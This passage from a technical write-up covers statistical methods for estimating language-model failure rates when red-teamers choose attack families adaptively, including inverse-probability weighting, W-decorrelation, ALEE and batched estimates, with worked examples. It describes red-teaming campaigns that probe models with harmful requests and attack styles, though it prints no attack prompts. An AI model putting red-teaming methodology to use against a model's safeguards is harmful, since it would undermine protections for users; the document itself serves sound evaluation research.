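An attacker that learns during the test breaks the statistical model in a different way. Suppose a family's failure rate rises from 5% to 25% as the attacker refines its prompts. The observed rate is then an average over the learning period and estimates neither the untrained attacker's rate nor the trained attacker's. Learning can also undo stability, because a family that gets more probes through early luck also gets better attacks, which lead to still more probes. None of these theorems covers such feedback. The developer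 can avoid it by letting the attacker learn first, then freezing the model that writes the prompts and starting a new count.

The theorems also assume that T is fixed, so they do not apply when a tester stops because the results look interesting. Human testers do not choose probes by a formula, so their counts cannot be analysed mathematically, and the log of a single campaign is not enough to estimate how much those counts would vary. Repeated campaigns could show large variation, but they could not prove that the tester's choices would stabilise in a longer test.

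## Weighting by recorded selection probabilities

UCB makes the number of probes per family predictable, so ordinary intervals remain valid. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy don't do this when families tie, but both choose at random, with probabilities that software can compute and save. A tester can use the saved probabilities to correct for the selection afterwards, even if another run would have divided the probes quite differently. Dividing each outcome by its selection probability removes the bias. Weighting the rounds then makes the total variance predictable, which restores the normal approximation.

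### What the tester has to record

The tester must make every choice at random, keep each family's selection probability above a floor, and save the probabilities before each draw. Mixing the selection rule with uniform choice provides a floor. If the rule alone would pick family k with probability r_t(k), the tester uses

e_t(k) = ε/K + (1 − ε)·r_t(k)

With seven families and ε = 0.35, no family's probability falls below 5%.

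For Thompson sampling, r_t(k) is the probability that family k produces the highest draw. Software can estimate this probability by repeating the draws a few thousand times. If the software then samples a family using these estimates, instead of making one more Thompson draw, the logged probabilities are exactly the ones it used.

Pure UCB makes no random choices, so its log contains no usable selection probabilities to divide by. Some analysts substitute estimated probabilities, such as each family's share of past picks, but Hadad and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a normally distributed estimate.

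The log must contain the probabilities of all K families in every round, because the weighted estimate for one family also uses the rounds in which the tester picked a different family.

Human testers can work this way too. Before each probe, the tester writes down a probability for every family and uses a random number to pick one. The probabilities can be based on hunches, because the theory only requires that they be fixed before the draw and that the draw follow them.

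### Scores with the right average

Fix one family k and write e_t for its selection probability in round t. Its inverse probability weighting (IPW) score is Y_t/e_t if the tester picks the family and 0 otherwise. Given the history, the tester picks the family with probability e_t and then sees a failure with probability p_k, so

E[1{A_t = k}·Y_t/e_t | H_t] = e_t·p_k/e_t = p_k

The average of the T scores is therefore unbiased. Unlike the observed rate, it divides by the fixed number T instead of by N_k.

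Augmented IPW (AIPW) starts from a guess m_t at the failure rate and corrects it whenever the tester picks the family:

Γ_t = m_t + 1{A_t = k}·(Y_t − m_t)/e_t

The guess m_t may depend only on the history. A natural choice is the family's observed rate before round t. Given the history, the expected score is m_t + (p_k − m_t) = p_k, even if the guess is poor. A guess of 0 gives the IPW score.

A good guess lowers the variance, which for a binary outcome is

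Var(Γ_t | H_t) = [p_k(1 − p_k) + (1 − e_t)·(p_k − m_t)²] / e_t

If e_t is 0.1 and a family has an 80% failure rate, augmentation with a perfect guess of that rate reduces the variance from 7.36 under IPW to 1.6. For a family with a 2% failure rate, the variance falls only from 0.1996 to 0.196, so augmentation barely helps when failures are rare.

Errors in the logged probabilities bias the estimate. If the log records a probability of 20% when the true one was 10%, the IPW scores average half the true failure rate. The AIPW scores average the midpoint between the guess and the true rate, so a good guess reduces this bias.

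### Weights that make the variance predictable

An interval can be invalid even when the scores are unbiased. With good guesses, the conditional variances of the scores add up to about p_k(1 − p_k)·Σ_t 1/e_t, which depends on the selection probabilities in that run. In the explore-then-commit example, this sum took one of two values, depending on which family led early. A floor on the selection probabilities limits the size of the sum, but the sum can still differ between runs.

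Hadad and colleagues therefore give each round a weight h_t, which may depend on the history but not on what happens in round t. Their estimate and its variance are

p̂_h = Σ_t h_t·Γ_t / Σ_t h_t

V̂ = Σ_t h_t²·(Γ_t − p̂_h)² / (Σ_t h_t)²

and the 95% interval is p̂_h ± 1.96·√V̂. They prove that the standardised error becomes normal under three main conditions:

- **Enough information.** (Σ h_t)² must grow without limit relative to the expected value of Σ h_t²/e_t, so that the variance of the estimate shrinks to zero.
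- **Predictable variance.** Σ h_t²/e_t must be close to its expected value in nearly every run.
- **No dominant rounds.** A few rounds with tiny selection probabilities must not supply most of the variance.

The weight h_t = √e_t meets the second condition exactly, because h_t²/e_t equals 1 in every round. The sum is therefore T in every run, under any selection rule. The other two conditions hold if the selection probability falls no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1. This excludes the most aggressive bandit rules, which probe weak families too rarely.

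The theorem also requires the guess m_t to converge. If its limit is not the true failure rate, the selection probability must converge too, because multiplying the variance by h_t² = e_t leaves p_k(1 − p_k) + (1 − e_t)·(p_k − m_t)², which still varies with e_t if the guess stays wrong.

Dividing by Σ h_t, which is random, brings back a small bias that becomes negligible in large samples. The weights also reduce precision somewhat compared with the ideal. The table gives standard errors for a family with a 30% failure rate in a test of 1,000 probes, assuming good guesses. The family's selection probability is 50% for the first 500 rounds and then drops to 10% or 1%.

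| Weight h_t | Drop to 10% | Drop to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain AIPW) | 3.5 points | 10.3 points |
| √e_t | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| e_t | 2.6 points | 2.9 points |

Setting the weights h_t equal to e_t gives the smallest variance and nearly reproduces the observed rate. But h_t²/e_t then equals e_t, so its sum is again unpredictable.

Hadad and colleagues propose a compromise for Thompson sampling called two-point allocation. Each round receives a share of the variance not yet allocated, so the total is still fixed. The share is a weighted average of the shares implied by two forecasts. In one, the family remains a favourite until the end of the test, and in the other, its selection probability falls as fast as the floor permits. The first forecast gets weight e_t because, under Thompson sampling, e_t is the current probability that the family is the best.

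The same approach gives intervals for comparisons and mixtures of families. To compare two families, the tester subtracts one weighted estimate from the other and adds their variances. Hadad and colleagues justify this under slightly stronger conditions. For a stated mixture with shares w_k, the score in each round is Σ_k w_k·Γ_t(k), and the weight that keeps the variance constant is 1/√(Σ_k w_k²/e_t(k)).

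### A ten-round log by hand

Suppose family A has a selection probability of 0.5 in rounds 1 to 5 and 0.1 in rounds 6 to 10. The tester draws it in rounds 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the model fails in rounds 3 and 8. The AIPW scores use a fixed guess of 0.4.

| Round | e_t | Outcome | IPW score | AIPW score | √e_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.707 |
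| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.707 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.5 | Not drawn | 0 | 0.4 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 0.316 |
| 6, 7, 9 and 10 | 0.1 | Not drawn | 0 | 0.4 | 0.316 |

The observed rate is 2/4, or 50%. The IPW scores add up to 12, so their average is 120%, which is impossible for a failure rate. The failure in round 8 contributes 10 of those 12 points.

The square-root weights add up to 5 × 0.707 + 5 × 0.316 = 5.117. Weighted IPW gives

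(0.707 × 2 + 0.316 × 10) / 5.117 = 89%

and the same calculation with the AIPW scores gives 72%. The variance formula then gives a standard error of 44 points, so the 95% interval would run from −14% to 157%. The example shows only the arithmetic, because four draws are far too few for a normal interval.

Hadad and colleagues also mention a version whose estimates always stay between 0 and 1. It averages only the family's own outcomes, each weighted by h_t/e_t, which is 1/√e_t here. For this log, it gives 62%. In their simulations it performed almost the same as weighted AIPW, and it is easier to explain in a report on a single family.

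### How the weighted intervals performed

Hadad and colleagues tested the method in the three-arm simulations where ordinary intervals had under-covered badly. They selected arms by Thompson sampling with a floor of (1/3)·t^(−0.7) and repeated each test 100,000 times.

Plain AIPW was unbiased but performed very poorly. When one arm was clearly worse than the others, the rule rarely chose it, and the large inverse probabilities made that arm's interval very wide. When all three arms were equal, the standardised errors were far from normal.

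Both weighted estimates had approximately normal errors, and their intervals had roughly correct coverage, even for a weak arm with about 50 observations. Two-point allocation gave narrower intervals than square-root weights. The plain observed mean often had a smaller mean squared error than either, especially when the arms clearly differed, so the weights mainly improve the interval. Hadad and colleagues do not prove that their intervals are as narrow as possible.

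Their outcomes had uniform noise between −1 and 1, which a normal approximation handles much better than rare failures. If a family has no recorded failures, every IPW score is 0, so the estimated variance is also 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does.

Their floor would also be too low for most red-teaming. Over 1,000 rounds, it guarantees each family only about eight probes on average, while a constant 5% floor guarantees 50. As with UCB, families that rarely produce failures still need reserved probes, and the tester must fix the test length in advance.

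### Choosing the attack to suit the request

In many red-teaming systems, each round starts with a harmful request, and the selection rule picks an attack style to suit it. The target may then be the failure rate under some stated way of matching styles to requests, such as using every style equally often on each request. Let g*(a | s) be the probability of style a for request s under the stated matching, and g_t(a | s) the probability that the tester actually used. The AIPW score becomes

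Σ_a g*(a | S_t)·m_t(a, S_t) + [g*(A_t | S_t) / g_t(A_t | S_t)]·(Y_t − m_t(A_t, S_t))

where S_t is the request in round t and m_t(a, s) is a guess at the failure rate of style a on request s. Square-root weights no longer fix the variance, because it also depends on how failure rates differ between requests.

In one of two 2021 solutions that Bibaut and Kallus describe, Bibaut and colleagues divide each score by an estimate of its conditional standard deviation. Because each round supplies only one score, too little to estimate a standard deviation, they reuse the earlier rounds, reweighted to represent the current selection probabilities. Their method needs a floor on the selection probabilities that falls no faster than 1/√t and a limit on how complex the selection rule can be.

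Zhan and colleagues avoid estimating outcome variances by basing the weights on Σ_a g*(a | S_t)²/g_t(a | S_t), which measures how much the inverse probabilities inflate the variance. The review prints this sum as the weight, but to steady the variance, the weight must fall as the sum rises. Their guarantee requires the inverse probabilities to settle to nearly the same values in every run. This usually happens if one style is clearly best for each request, but it can fail if two styles tie on some kind of request.

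### Failure rates that drift

The methods so far assume that a family's failure rate stays the same throughout the test. This may not hold if the developer updates the model halfway through or the requests become harder. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, drop the assumption. They treat the outcome that family k would have produced in round t as a fixed, unknown number y_t(k), so the only randomness comes from the tester's draws. They estimate the average of y_t(k) over all T rounds, which is the failure rate the family would have shown if the tester had used it in every round.

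Plain IPW is exactly unbiased for this target, but weighted estimates are not, because they count some rounds more than others. Suppose a family fails 10% of the time in the first half of a test and 30% in the second, while its selection probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Its average failure rate is 20%. An estimate with square-root weights would instead centre on 16.2%, and the ordinary observed rate would be about 13.3%.

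Without weights, the variance has to become predictable in some other way. Li and Zhao prove that the IPW estimate is approximately normal if the inverse selection probabilities vary less and less between runs, or if the rule uses only recent history. For example, a rule with a 5% floor that uses only the last 100 probes qualifies, even if its probabilities never settle. Early luck cannot determine the whole test, because later selections don't depend directly on early results. If the floor falls over time, it must fall more slowly than 1/√T. The variance must also stay clear of zero, which is again a problem for a family that never fails.

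This theory assumes that any drift would have happened whichever families the tester picked. An attacker that learns from earlier probes breaks this assumption, because the outcome in round 900 then depends on the earlier picks. The IPW scores would still average out to the failure rates along that run, but those rates are the target of the estimate and would differ in another run, and Li and Zhao's theorem does not cover this case.

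### Adaptive sampling from a prompt bank

The same scores can estimate the mean failure rate over a prompt bank if each prompt is treated as an option with its own selection probability. The estimates for individual prompts don't have to be accurate, because the target is the average over all prompts.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use this idea in a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). The bank has N prompts, and prompt j has a fixed outcome z_j, equal to 0 or 1. In round t, the evaluator draws prompt I_t with probability q_t(I_t) and already has a prediction p̂_j for every prompt. The score is

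φ_t = (1/N)·Σ_j p̂_j + (z_{I_t} − p̂_{I_t}) / (N·q_t(I_t))

The first term is the predicted mean for the whole bank, and the second corrects it with the new outcome. The estimate is the average score over n draws. It is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, but good predictions narrow the interval.

FAQ bases its predictions on earlier models' results. Its factor model describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers and predicts an outcome from how well the two lists match. Early draws favour questions that reveal most about the new model, and later draws favour questions with uncertain outcomes, in proportion to √(p̂_j(1 − p̂_j)). This later weighting would minimise the variance if the predictions were exactly right. By default, FAQ also spreads 5% of the selection probability evenly across all N questions.

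Wu and colleagues fitted the factor model to about 2,200 older language models and tested FAQ on about 2,200 newer ones, with 100 runs for each. On MMLU-Pro, a bank of 12,032 exam questions, 1,500 draws gave an interval as narrow as uniform sampling would give with 7,515. This fivefold reduction was the largest in the study. Compared with the best of several other methods, FAQ reduced the number of draws needed by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets.

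The savings depend on having records from earlier models. When Wu and colleagues had no past results for a bank and used information from another, the gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.32-fold. Tuning the method also requires extra queries to other models.

FAQ draws with replacement, so the same question can come up twice. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent repeats by setting the probability of used questions to zero and rescaling the rest. Coverage fell substantially at moderate and large budgets, and accuracy hardly improved. The formula still divided by the original q_t, although the draws now came from different probabilities. An incorrect log creates the same mismatch, and a developer could easily introduce it by filtering out duplicate prompts.

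The normal approximation matters a great deal here. With the 5% uniform share, one score can differ from the truth by up to about 20. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which assumes only such a limit on each step, gives a 95% half-width for 1,200 draws of

20·√(2·ln 40/1,200) = 1.57

This is wider than the range from 0 to 1. Under uniform sampling, a normal interval with the same number of draws has a half-width of at most 0.028. Wu and colleagues note that sharper inequalities may exist.

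All of these tests used capability benchmarks, and safety prompts could behave differently. Suppose 90% of a bank's prompts fail 0.1% of the time and the other 10% fail 30% of the time. With perfect predictions, sampling with the ideal selection probabilities takes about a quarter as many draws as uniform sampling. But one unexpected failure on a prompt with the floor selection probability can move an estimate based on 1,200 draws by 1.7 percentage points, when the mean failure rate for the whole bank is only 3.1%. Red-teamers look for this kind of surprise, so they may want a much larger uniform share than 5%.

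### Coverage lost without weighting

Public leaderboards such as Arena let users vote between two models' answers and choose the pairs adaptively, but evaluators may leave out the weights when they analyze the votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes PP-Rank, which combines IPW with predictions from an automated judge. These predictions serve the same purpose as the guess m_t in AIPW.

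The test used real prompts and answers from ten models, with votes simulated by a separate scoring model. Each trial had 10,000 votes, and every selection rule picked a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time. The table gives the worst coverage across the 45 pairs of models for nominal 90% intervals on the difference in their scores.

| Selection rule | Votes, no weighting | Votes with IPW | PP-Rank |
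|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pairs among the five leaders | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Favouring closely matched pairs | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 88% |

The 2024 rule lost nothing because it spread the votes almost evenly. Under the other rules, much of the loss probably comes from a change in what the scores estimate. The scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Real preferences fit this model only roughly, so the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs receive the most votes, and collecting more votes would not remove the error. Similarly, the pooled failure rate in red-teaming depends on which kinds of probe red-teamers choose most often, and running more probes would not remove that error.

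The judge's predictions reduced mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with IPW alone. An estimate based on the judge alone had worst-case coverage of 0% under every rule.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that predictions cannot fully replace random sampling. If a pair's selection probability tends to zero and votes remain noisy, no well-behaved estimator of the pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks like 1/√T. Hadad and colleagues' intervals remain valid when the floor on selection probabilities falls slowly, but they narrow more slowly than 1/√T. A constant floor avoids this slowdown but requires more probes on unproductive families.

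### When uniform sampling does as well

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in the preliminary paper *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, question how much active sampling helps. They study the same prompt-bank problem but require intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. They measured how many draws each selection rule needed to reach a given interval width on synthetic banks. No rule was always best, and uniform sampling was often competitive.

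In one comparison, one of Hsu and Shekhar's two interval methods needed far more draws with active sampling than with uniform sampling, even though the selection rule had access to every question's true success probability. That method uses the smallest selection probability in the bank to limit how much a single outcome can count. Concentrating the sampling on some questions lowers that minimum, which weakens the evidence from every draw. Hsu and Shekhar cite a similar argument by Sfyraki and Wang (2026) for items that arrive in a fixed order.

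Wu and colleagues obtained the fivefold saving with a normal interval, a fixed budget and thousands of earlier models, so these results do not contradict it. In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, the intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones. New attacks and newly trained defences create such differences, so a red-teamer without a good record of similar models has little reason to expect large savings. Uniform sampling from the bank also produces independent draws, so the Wilson interval applies directly and the tester does not need to log probabilities.

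## Debiasing when selection probabilities are unknown

Adaptive weighting requires selection probabilities, but logs from human testers and from deterministic rules such as UCB cannot provide them. These logs usually do record, in order, which family each probe came from and how the model responded. Several methods construct confidence intervals from that record alone, but they require enough probes from every family, and one also requires the probes to be run in batches.

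### W-decorrelation

The observed rate gives each of a family's outcomes the weight 1/N_k, and its bias arises because N_k depends on those same outcomes. Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, correct the observed rate with weights that do not depend on what happens later. For one family, their W-decorrelated estimate is

p̃_k = p̂_k + Σ_i w_i·(Y_i − p̂_k)

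where the sum runs over the family's probes in order and Y_i is the outcome of its i-th probe. Subtracting the true rate p_k from both sides splits the error in two:

p̃_k − p_k = (1 − Σ_i w_i)·(p̂_k − p_k) + Σ_i w_i·(Y_i − p_k)

The first term is the part of the original error that the correction does not remove, including its bias. The second is random noise with mean zero, provided each w_i depends only on the history before probe i. Given that history, w_i is constant and Y_i − p_k has mean zero, so their product has mean zero. The weight 1/N_k violates this condition because N_k is unknown until the end. With that weight the first term is zero, but p̃_k equals p̂_k and the second term contains all the bias.

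Deshpande and colleagues choose the weights one at a time. Each new weight w minimises

(1 − Σ_{j<i} w_j − w)² + λ·w²

The first part penalises leftover error and the second penalises variance, with λ setting the balance. The solution is

w_i = (1 − Σ_{j<i} w_j) / (λ + 1)

With λ = 9, each probe gets a tenth of the remaining weight, so the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. After 20 probes, 12% (0.9²⁰) of the original estimate's error remains.

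Suppose those 20 probes produce failures on probes 1, 4, 5, 11 and 18. The observed rate is 25%. The weights of the five failures add up to 0.290, and the leftover 12% of the observed rate adds 0.030, so the corrected rate is 32%. It is higher because three of the five failures came early. The interval is

p̃_k ± 1.96·√(p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)·Σ_i w_i²)

which runs from 13% to 51%. Deshpande and colleagues assume the same noise variance in every family, which is wrong for binary outcomes with different failure rates. With separate families, the calculation for one family uses only that family's outcomes, so the tester can use its own variance, as here.

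This standard error omits the leftover term. If the tester had fixed the 20 probes in advance, the true standard error would be about 10% larger, and the interval's coverage would be about 92%. More probes remove the leftover error but add little precision, because Σ w_i² approaches 1/(2λ + 1) as N_k grows. With λ = 9, the estimate is never more precise than an average of about 19 independent probes.

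### How much exploration W-decorrelation needs

A larger λ gives a narrower interval but requires more probes to remove the bias. For separate families, it is sufficient that every family receives more than λ·log log T probes in all but a fraction 1/T of runs, where T is the total number of probes. It is also sufficient that each family's selection probabilities add up to at least a large constant times √T, which a fixed minimum probability ensures in a long test.

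For 1,000 probes, log log T is 1.93. If every family is guaranteed at least 100 probes, λ can be as high as 51. At λ = 51, a family with exactly 100 probes keeps 14% of its original error. A family with 700 probes loses almost all of its error, but its interval is as wide as one from 103 independent probes, which is 2.6 times as wide as the Wald interval.

The tester must set λ before seeing the counts, because otherwise the weights would depend on later outcomes. In their experiments, Deshpande and colleagues set λ to the 5th percentile of the smaller family's count under the selection rule. This requires simulating the rule, which is possible for UCB but not for a human tester. With human testers, the protocol has to guarantee a minimum count, for example by instructing them to send at least 100 probes from every family.

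Their main experiment had two arms with equal means and was run 5,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run. The intervals were for the average of the two means, and the selection rules were epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a variant of UCB. W-decorrelated intervals had better coverage than ordinary ones throughout and often reached the nominal level, but they were wider. The experiment also included intervals from a general inequality that holds for any selection rule, and their coverage was close to 100% at every nominal level. W-decorrelated intervals were narrower than these under UCB. Under the other two rules, they were narrower at moderate confidence levels and about as wide at high ones.

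### Online debiasing

W-decorrelation uses one λ for all families, so the least-tested family limits the precision of every estimate. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Inference in Adaptive Linear Regression*, let the precision depend on each family's own count. Their online debiasing estimate for one family is

p̃_k = p̂_k + (1/√N_k)·Σ_i w_i·(Y_i − p̂_k)

The weights again use only the past, but they now adjust to the running number of probes from the family. The resulting standard error is

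√(p_k(1 − p_k)·log T·log log T / N_k)

Every family must receive at least (log T)² probes, which is 48 for a test of 1,000 probes and 191 for a test of a million. If a family received fewer, the tester can add the missing probes afterwards. The theorem also assumes that the noise variance is constant.

Online debiasing is more precise than W-decorrelation in long tests. Suppose one family receives 998,000 of a million probes and the least-tested family receives 191. Online debiasing estimates the leading family's rate as precisely as about 27,500 independent probes would. W-decorrelation estimates it as precisely as about 146 would, because the least-tested family's 191 probes limit λ. In a test of 1,000 probes, the advantage disappears. Under either method, a family with 700 probes gets the precision of about 50 independent probes. By the formula above, online debiasing gives a family with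 48 probes the precision of fewer than four.

Khamaru and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with two arms of equal mean, normal noise and 1,000 rounds. The selection rule is described as Thompson sampling in the text but as UCB in a caption. Online debiasing had appropriate coverage at every confidence level. One-sided ordinary intervals had coverage well below the nominal level in one direction. W-decorrelated intervals had coverage below the nominal level in both directions, despite being wider than the online debiasing intervals. This result is less favourable to W-decorrelation than the earlier experiment, and the choice of λ could explain some of the difference.

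The reported widths are hard to reconcile with the formula. For 1,000 rounds, the formula makes the online interval 3.7 times as wide as the Wald interval, while a standard version of the general inequality gives an interval only about 1.8 times as wide as the Wald interval for an arm with 500 observations. Yet in the simulation, the online intervals were always narrower than those from the general inequality. Khamaru and colleagues may have used smaller constants than they stated, or a looser form of the inequality. A tester with a budget near 1,000 rounds should compute both intervals before assuming that debiasing gives the narrower one.

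Khamaru and colleagues also prove that the extra error from adaptive sampling is unavoidable in the worst case for data with two or more features. For a single unknown rate, the squared error need only grow by a factor of order log log T.

Combining the families' standard errors in the usual way can give an invalid interval for a mixture of families or a difference between them, even though each family's own interval is valid. This is because the online estimate is normal after scaling by the counts, but the counts are random and may depend on the errors. Khamaru and colleagues provide a modified estimate for such targets, with a somewhat wider interval.

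### Adaptive linear estimating equations

Both corrections start from the biased observed rate and remove most of its error, so some bias always remains and may fade slowly. Ying, Khamaru and Zhang (2023), in *Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations*, avoid this by not using the observed rate at all. Their method, ALEE, finds the value p̃_k that solves

Σ_i w_i·(Y_i − p̃_k) = 0

For one family, the solution is a weighted average of the outcomes, Σ w_i·Y_i / Σ w_i. Its error is Σ w_i·(Y_i − p_k) / Σ w_i, whose numerator has mean zero if the weights use only the past. The 95% interval is

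p̃_k ± 1.96·√(p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)·Σ w_i²) / Σ w_i

The weights have to make Σ w_i² nearly the same in every run, even though N_k varies. Ying and colleagues use

w_i = f((s₀ + i)/s₀) / √s₀, with f(x) = √(log 2 / [x·log(e²x)·(log log(e²x))²])

where i counts the family's probes so far and s₀ is a number set in advance. Apart from the logarithms, the weights fall like 1/√i. They fall just fast enough for Σ w_i² to approach 1, while Σ w_i keeps growing and the interval keeps narrowing.

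In their bandit simulation, Ying and colleagues set s₀ to e²·log T, which is 51 for 1,000 probes. With that value, Σ w_i² rises only from 0.38 to 0.56 as N_k goes from 100 to 900. The variance of the numerator is therefore much more predictable than the count, though not yet close to its limit. The interval is about 6% wider than the Wald interval after 100 probes and 24% wider after 500. The first probe counts about ten times as much as the 500th, compared with more than 10,000 times as much under W-decorrelation with λ = 51.

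The exploration requirement is also weaker, since it only needs both s₀ and N_k/s₀ to grow without limit. A family can meet it with on the order of log T probes, which is roughly what efficient bandit rules give to weak families. Ying and colleagues recommend setting s₀ slightly below the best known lower bound on N_k, so choosing s₀ for a human tester also requires a guaranteed minimum number of probes per family.

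"Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations" tested its method, ALEE, on two arms with equal means, using an epsilon-greedy rule whose exploration rate fell over time. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value less often than intended. ALEE reached the target coverage with fairly narrow intervals. W-decorrelation and a general concentration inequality also reached it, but their intervals were much wider.

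Results were less clear when the data came from a linear model with many features. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% regions for all the weights at once, from 1,000 observations and 1,000 runs.

| Features | ALEE | Ordinary | W-decorrelation | General inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.0% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 91.0% | 88.1% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 84.7% | 27.6% | 100% |

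With 50 features, even ALEE fell slightly short of the target coverage, and W-decorrelation fell far short although its regions were larger than those from the general inequality. The theory assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the data grow, and 20 observations per feature is apparently too few. A red-teamer who describes each prompt by language, length, topic and style could easily reach 50 features, because each language, length category, topic and style needs its own weight.

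### Estimating differences batch by batch

Tied families cause trouble under bandit rules because the selection probability varies from run to run. If the rule updates only between batches, that probability stays constant within each batch, and the batch is an ordinary randomised experiment. Zhang and colleagues use this in batched least squares, which estimates the difference between two families. Suppose there are B batches of n probes, and batch b has N_b1 probes from family 1 and N_b2 from family 2. The method has three steps:

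1. In each batch, subtract the observed rate of family 2 from that of family 1 to get Δ̂_b. (The paper's displayed formula has the two families the wrong way round.)
2. Divide the error Δ̂_b − Δ by the batch's standard error, s_b = √(σ̂_b²·n / (N_b1·N_b2)), where σ̂_b² is the outcome variance estimated within the batch.
3. Add up the B standardised errors and divide by √B.

The result is approximately standard normal if the batches are large. Solving for Δ gives an estimate and a 95% interval:

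Δ̂ = Σ_b (Δ̂_b/s_b) / Σ_b (1/s_b), plus or minus 1.96·√B / Σ_b (1/s_b)

Here is an example with three batches of 100 probes.

| Batch | Family 1, failures/probes | Family 2, failures/probes | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/50 | 10/50 | 10 points | 8.7 points |
| 2 | 22/80 | 5/20 | 2.5 points | 11.2 points |
| 3 | 21/60 | 8/40 | 15 points | 9.2 points |

The combined difference is 9.6 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 20.5. The formula for s_b assumes equal variances in the two families. For binary outcomes with clearly different rates, the tester should instead add the two families' values of p̂(1 − p̂)/N. For small batches, Zhang and colleagues also replace 1.96 with a slightly larger value based on Student's t-distribution.

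Errors need to be standardised within each batch before the batches are combined. Luck in batch 1 may decide whether family 1 gets 20% or 80% of batch 2, but given that share, the standardised error in batch 2 is still approximately standard normal. This holds whatever happened in batch 1, so the standardised errors are approximately independent across batches, even though the share in batch 2 depends on batch 1. Pooling all the probes first would mix the random error in batch 1 with sample sizes that depend on it.

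The theorem requires the n selections within each batch to be independent random draws with one common probability, which must not approach 0 or 1 too quickly as n grows. The analyst does not need to know this probability, because the counts N_b1 and N_b2 take its place. For example, Thompson sampling software that updates after each batch and makes one draw per probe never calculates the selection probability, but its log is sufficient for this method.

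A human tester who reacts to every response does not meet the requirement. The tester could meet it by setting the shares before each batch and letting software draw the families. The number of batches also has to be fixed in advance, and a batch cannot end early because of its results.

A baseline that drifts between batches does not bias a batched estimate of the difference between two failure rates. Suppose harder requests raise two families' failure rates from 10% and 20% in the first batch to 30% and 40% in the second, so the true gap stays at 10 points. If the tester splits the first 100 probes 50/50 and the second 100 probes 10/90, the pooled rates are 13.3% and 32.9%, a gap of 19.5 points. Pooling makes the second family look worse than it is because most of its probes came from the harder batch. The batched estimate avoids this error because the expected gap within each batch is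 10 points.

If the gap changes between batches, Zhang and colleagues provide intervals that cover all the batches' gaps at once. With 25 batches, the normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.09, and each interval uses data from only one batch.

When failures are rare and batches are small, the standardised difference is often undefined. If both families fail 2% of the time, 60% of batches of 25 contain no failures, so their estimated variance is zero.

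### Comparing the methods on batched data

Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches on two arms with normally distributed outcomes, using batches of 25, selection probabilities between 10% and 90%, and 100,000 simulations. They tested whether the arms' means differed, with a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

With fewer than about 300 observations in total, batched least squares controlled false positives more reliably than adaptive weighting with square-root weights. With about 500 or more, adaptive weighting also had the correct error rate and was slightly better at detecting a true gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. Before making this comparison, Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for methods with too many false positives, which a tester could not do in practice. When the baseline drifted, only the batched method had a guarantee, and it detected differences much better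 than the others.

W-decorrelation controlled false positives but rarely detected the gap. The cautious choice of λ explains much of the low detection rate. Zhang and colleagues set λ to a very low percentile of the smaller arm's count, divided by the logarithm of the total sample size. With 625 observations, an arm that trails throughout gets about 70, or perhaps 50 in an unlucky run. Dividing 50 by log 625 gives a λ of about 8, which makes each mean only about as precise as an average of 17 independent observations.

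Adaptive weighting is therefore the better choice for a red-team that has saved its probabilities and has a budget above 500, if the model and the requests stay the same. Batched least squares suits smaller budgets and changing conditions, as long as failures are common enough to appear in most batches. The comparison predates ALEE, which may be the strongest option when choices are neither batched nor random.

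### What the log must still contain

All these methods require each probe's family to be fixed before the response arrives. If an analyst sorts a human tester's prompts into families afterwards and can see which ones worked, the labels depend on the outcomes. For example, a borderline prompt may be labelled "role-play" because it succeeded. The weights then depend on the current response as well as the past, so the weighted noise no longer averages zero. Labelling the prompts with the responses hidden avoids this.

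Families must also repeat, or a linear model must describe how failure rates depend on a prompt's features. A linear model can predict failure rates below 0 or above 1, and Ying and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to nonlinear models. The theorems for linear models also assume a constant noise variance, which binary outcomes do not have.

When the tester learns to write more effective prompts, the estimates can fall well below the current failure rate. Suppose a family fails on 5% of the first 20 probes and, after the tester has refined the prompts, on 25% of the next 80. The expected observed rate over all 100 probes is 21%. W-decorrelation with λ = 9 gives 88% of the weight to the first 20 probes, so its estimate centres on 7.4%. A developer who reads this as the family's current failure rate would underestimate it by a factor of more than three. ALEE's weights also favour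 early probes, though less strongly.

These methods also require the tester to keep exploring. If a tester abandons a family after three harmless responses, its observed rate is 0%. Every term Y_i − p̂_k is then zero, so W-decorrelation and online debiasing add a correction of zero. ALEE also returns 0%, and because the estimated variance is zero, all three intervals shrink to a single point. The same happens if the tester never repeats a kind of prompt. Each prompt is then a family with one probe, so its observed rate equals its only outcome and the log contains nothing to correct it with.

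## Intervals that hold under any selection rule and stopping time

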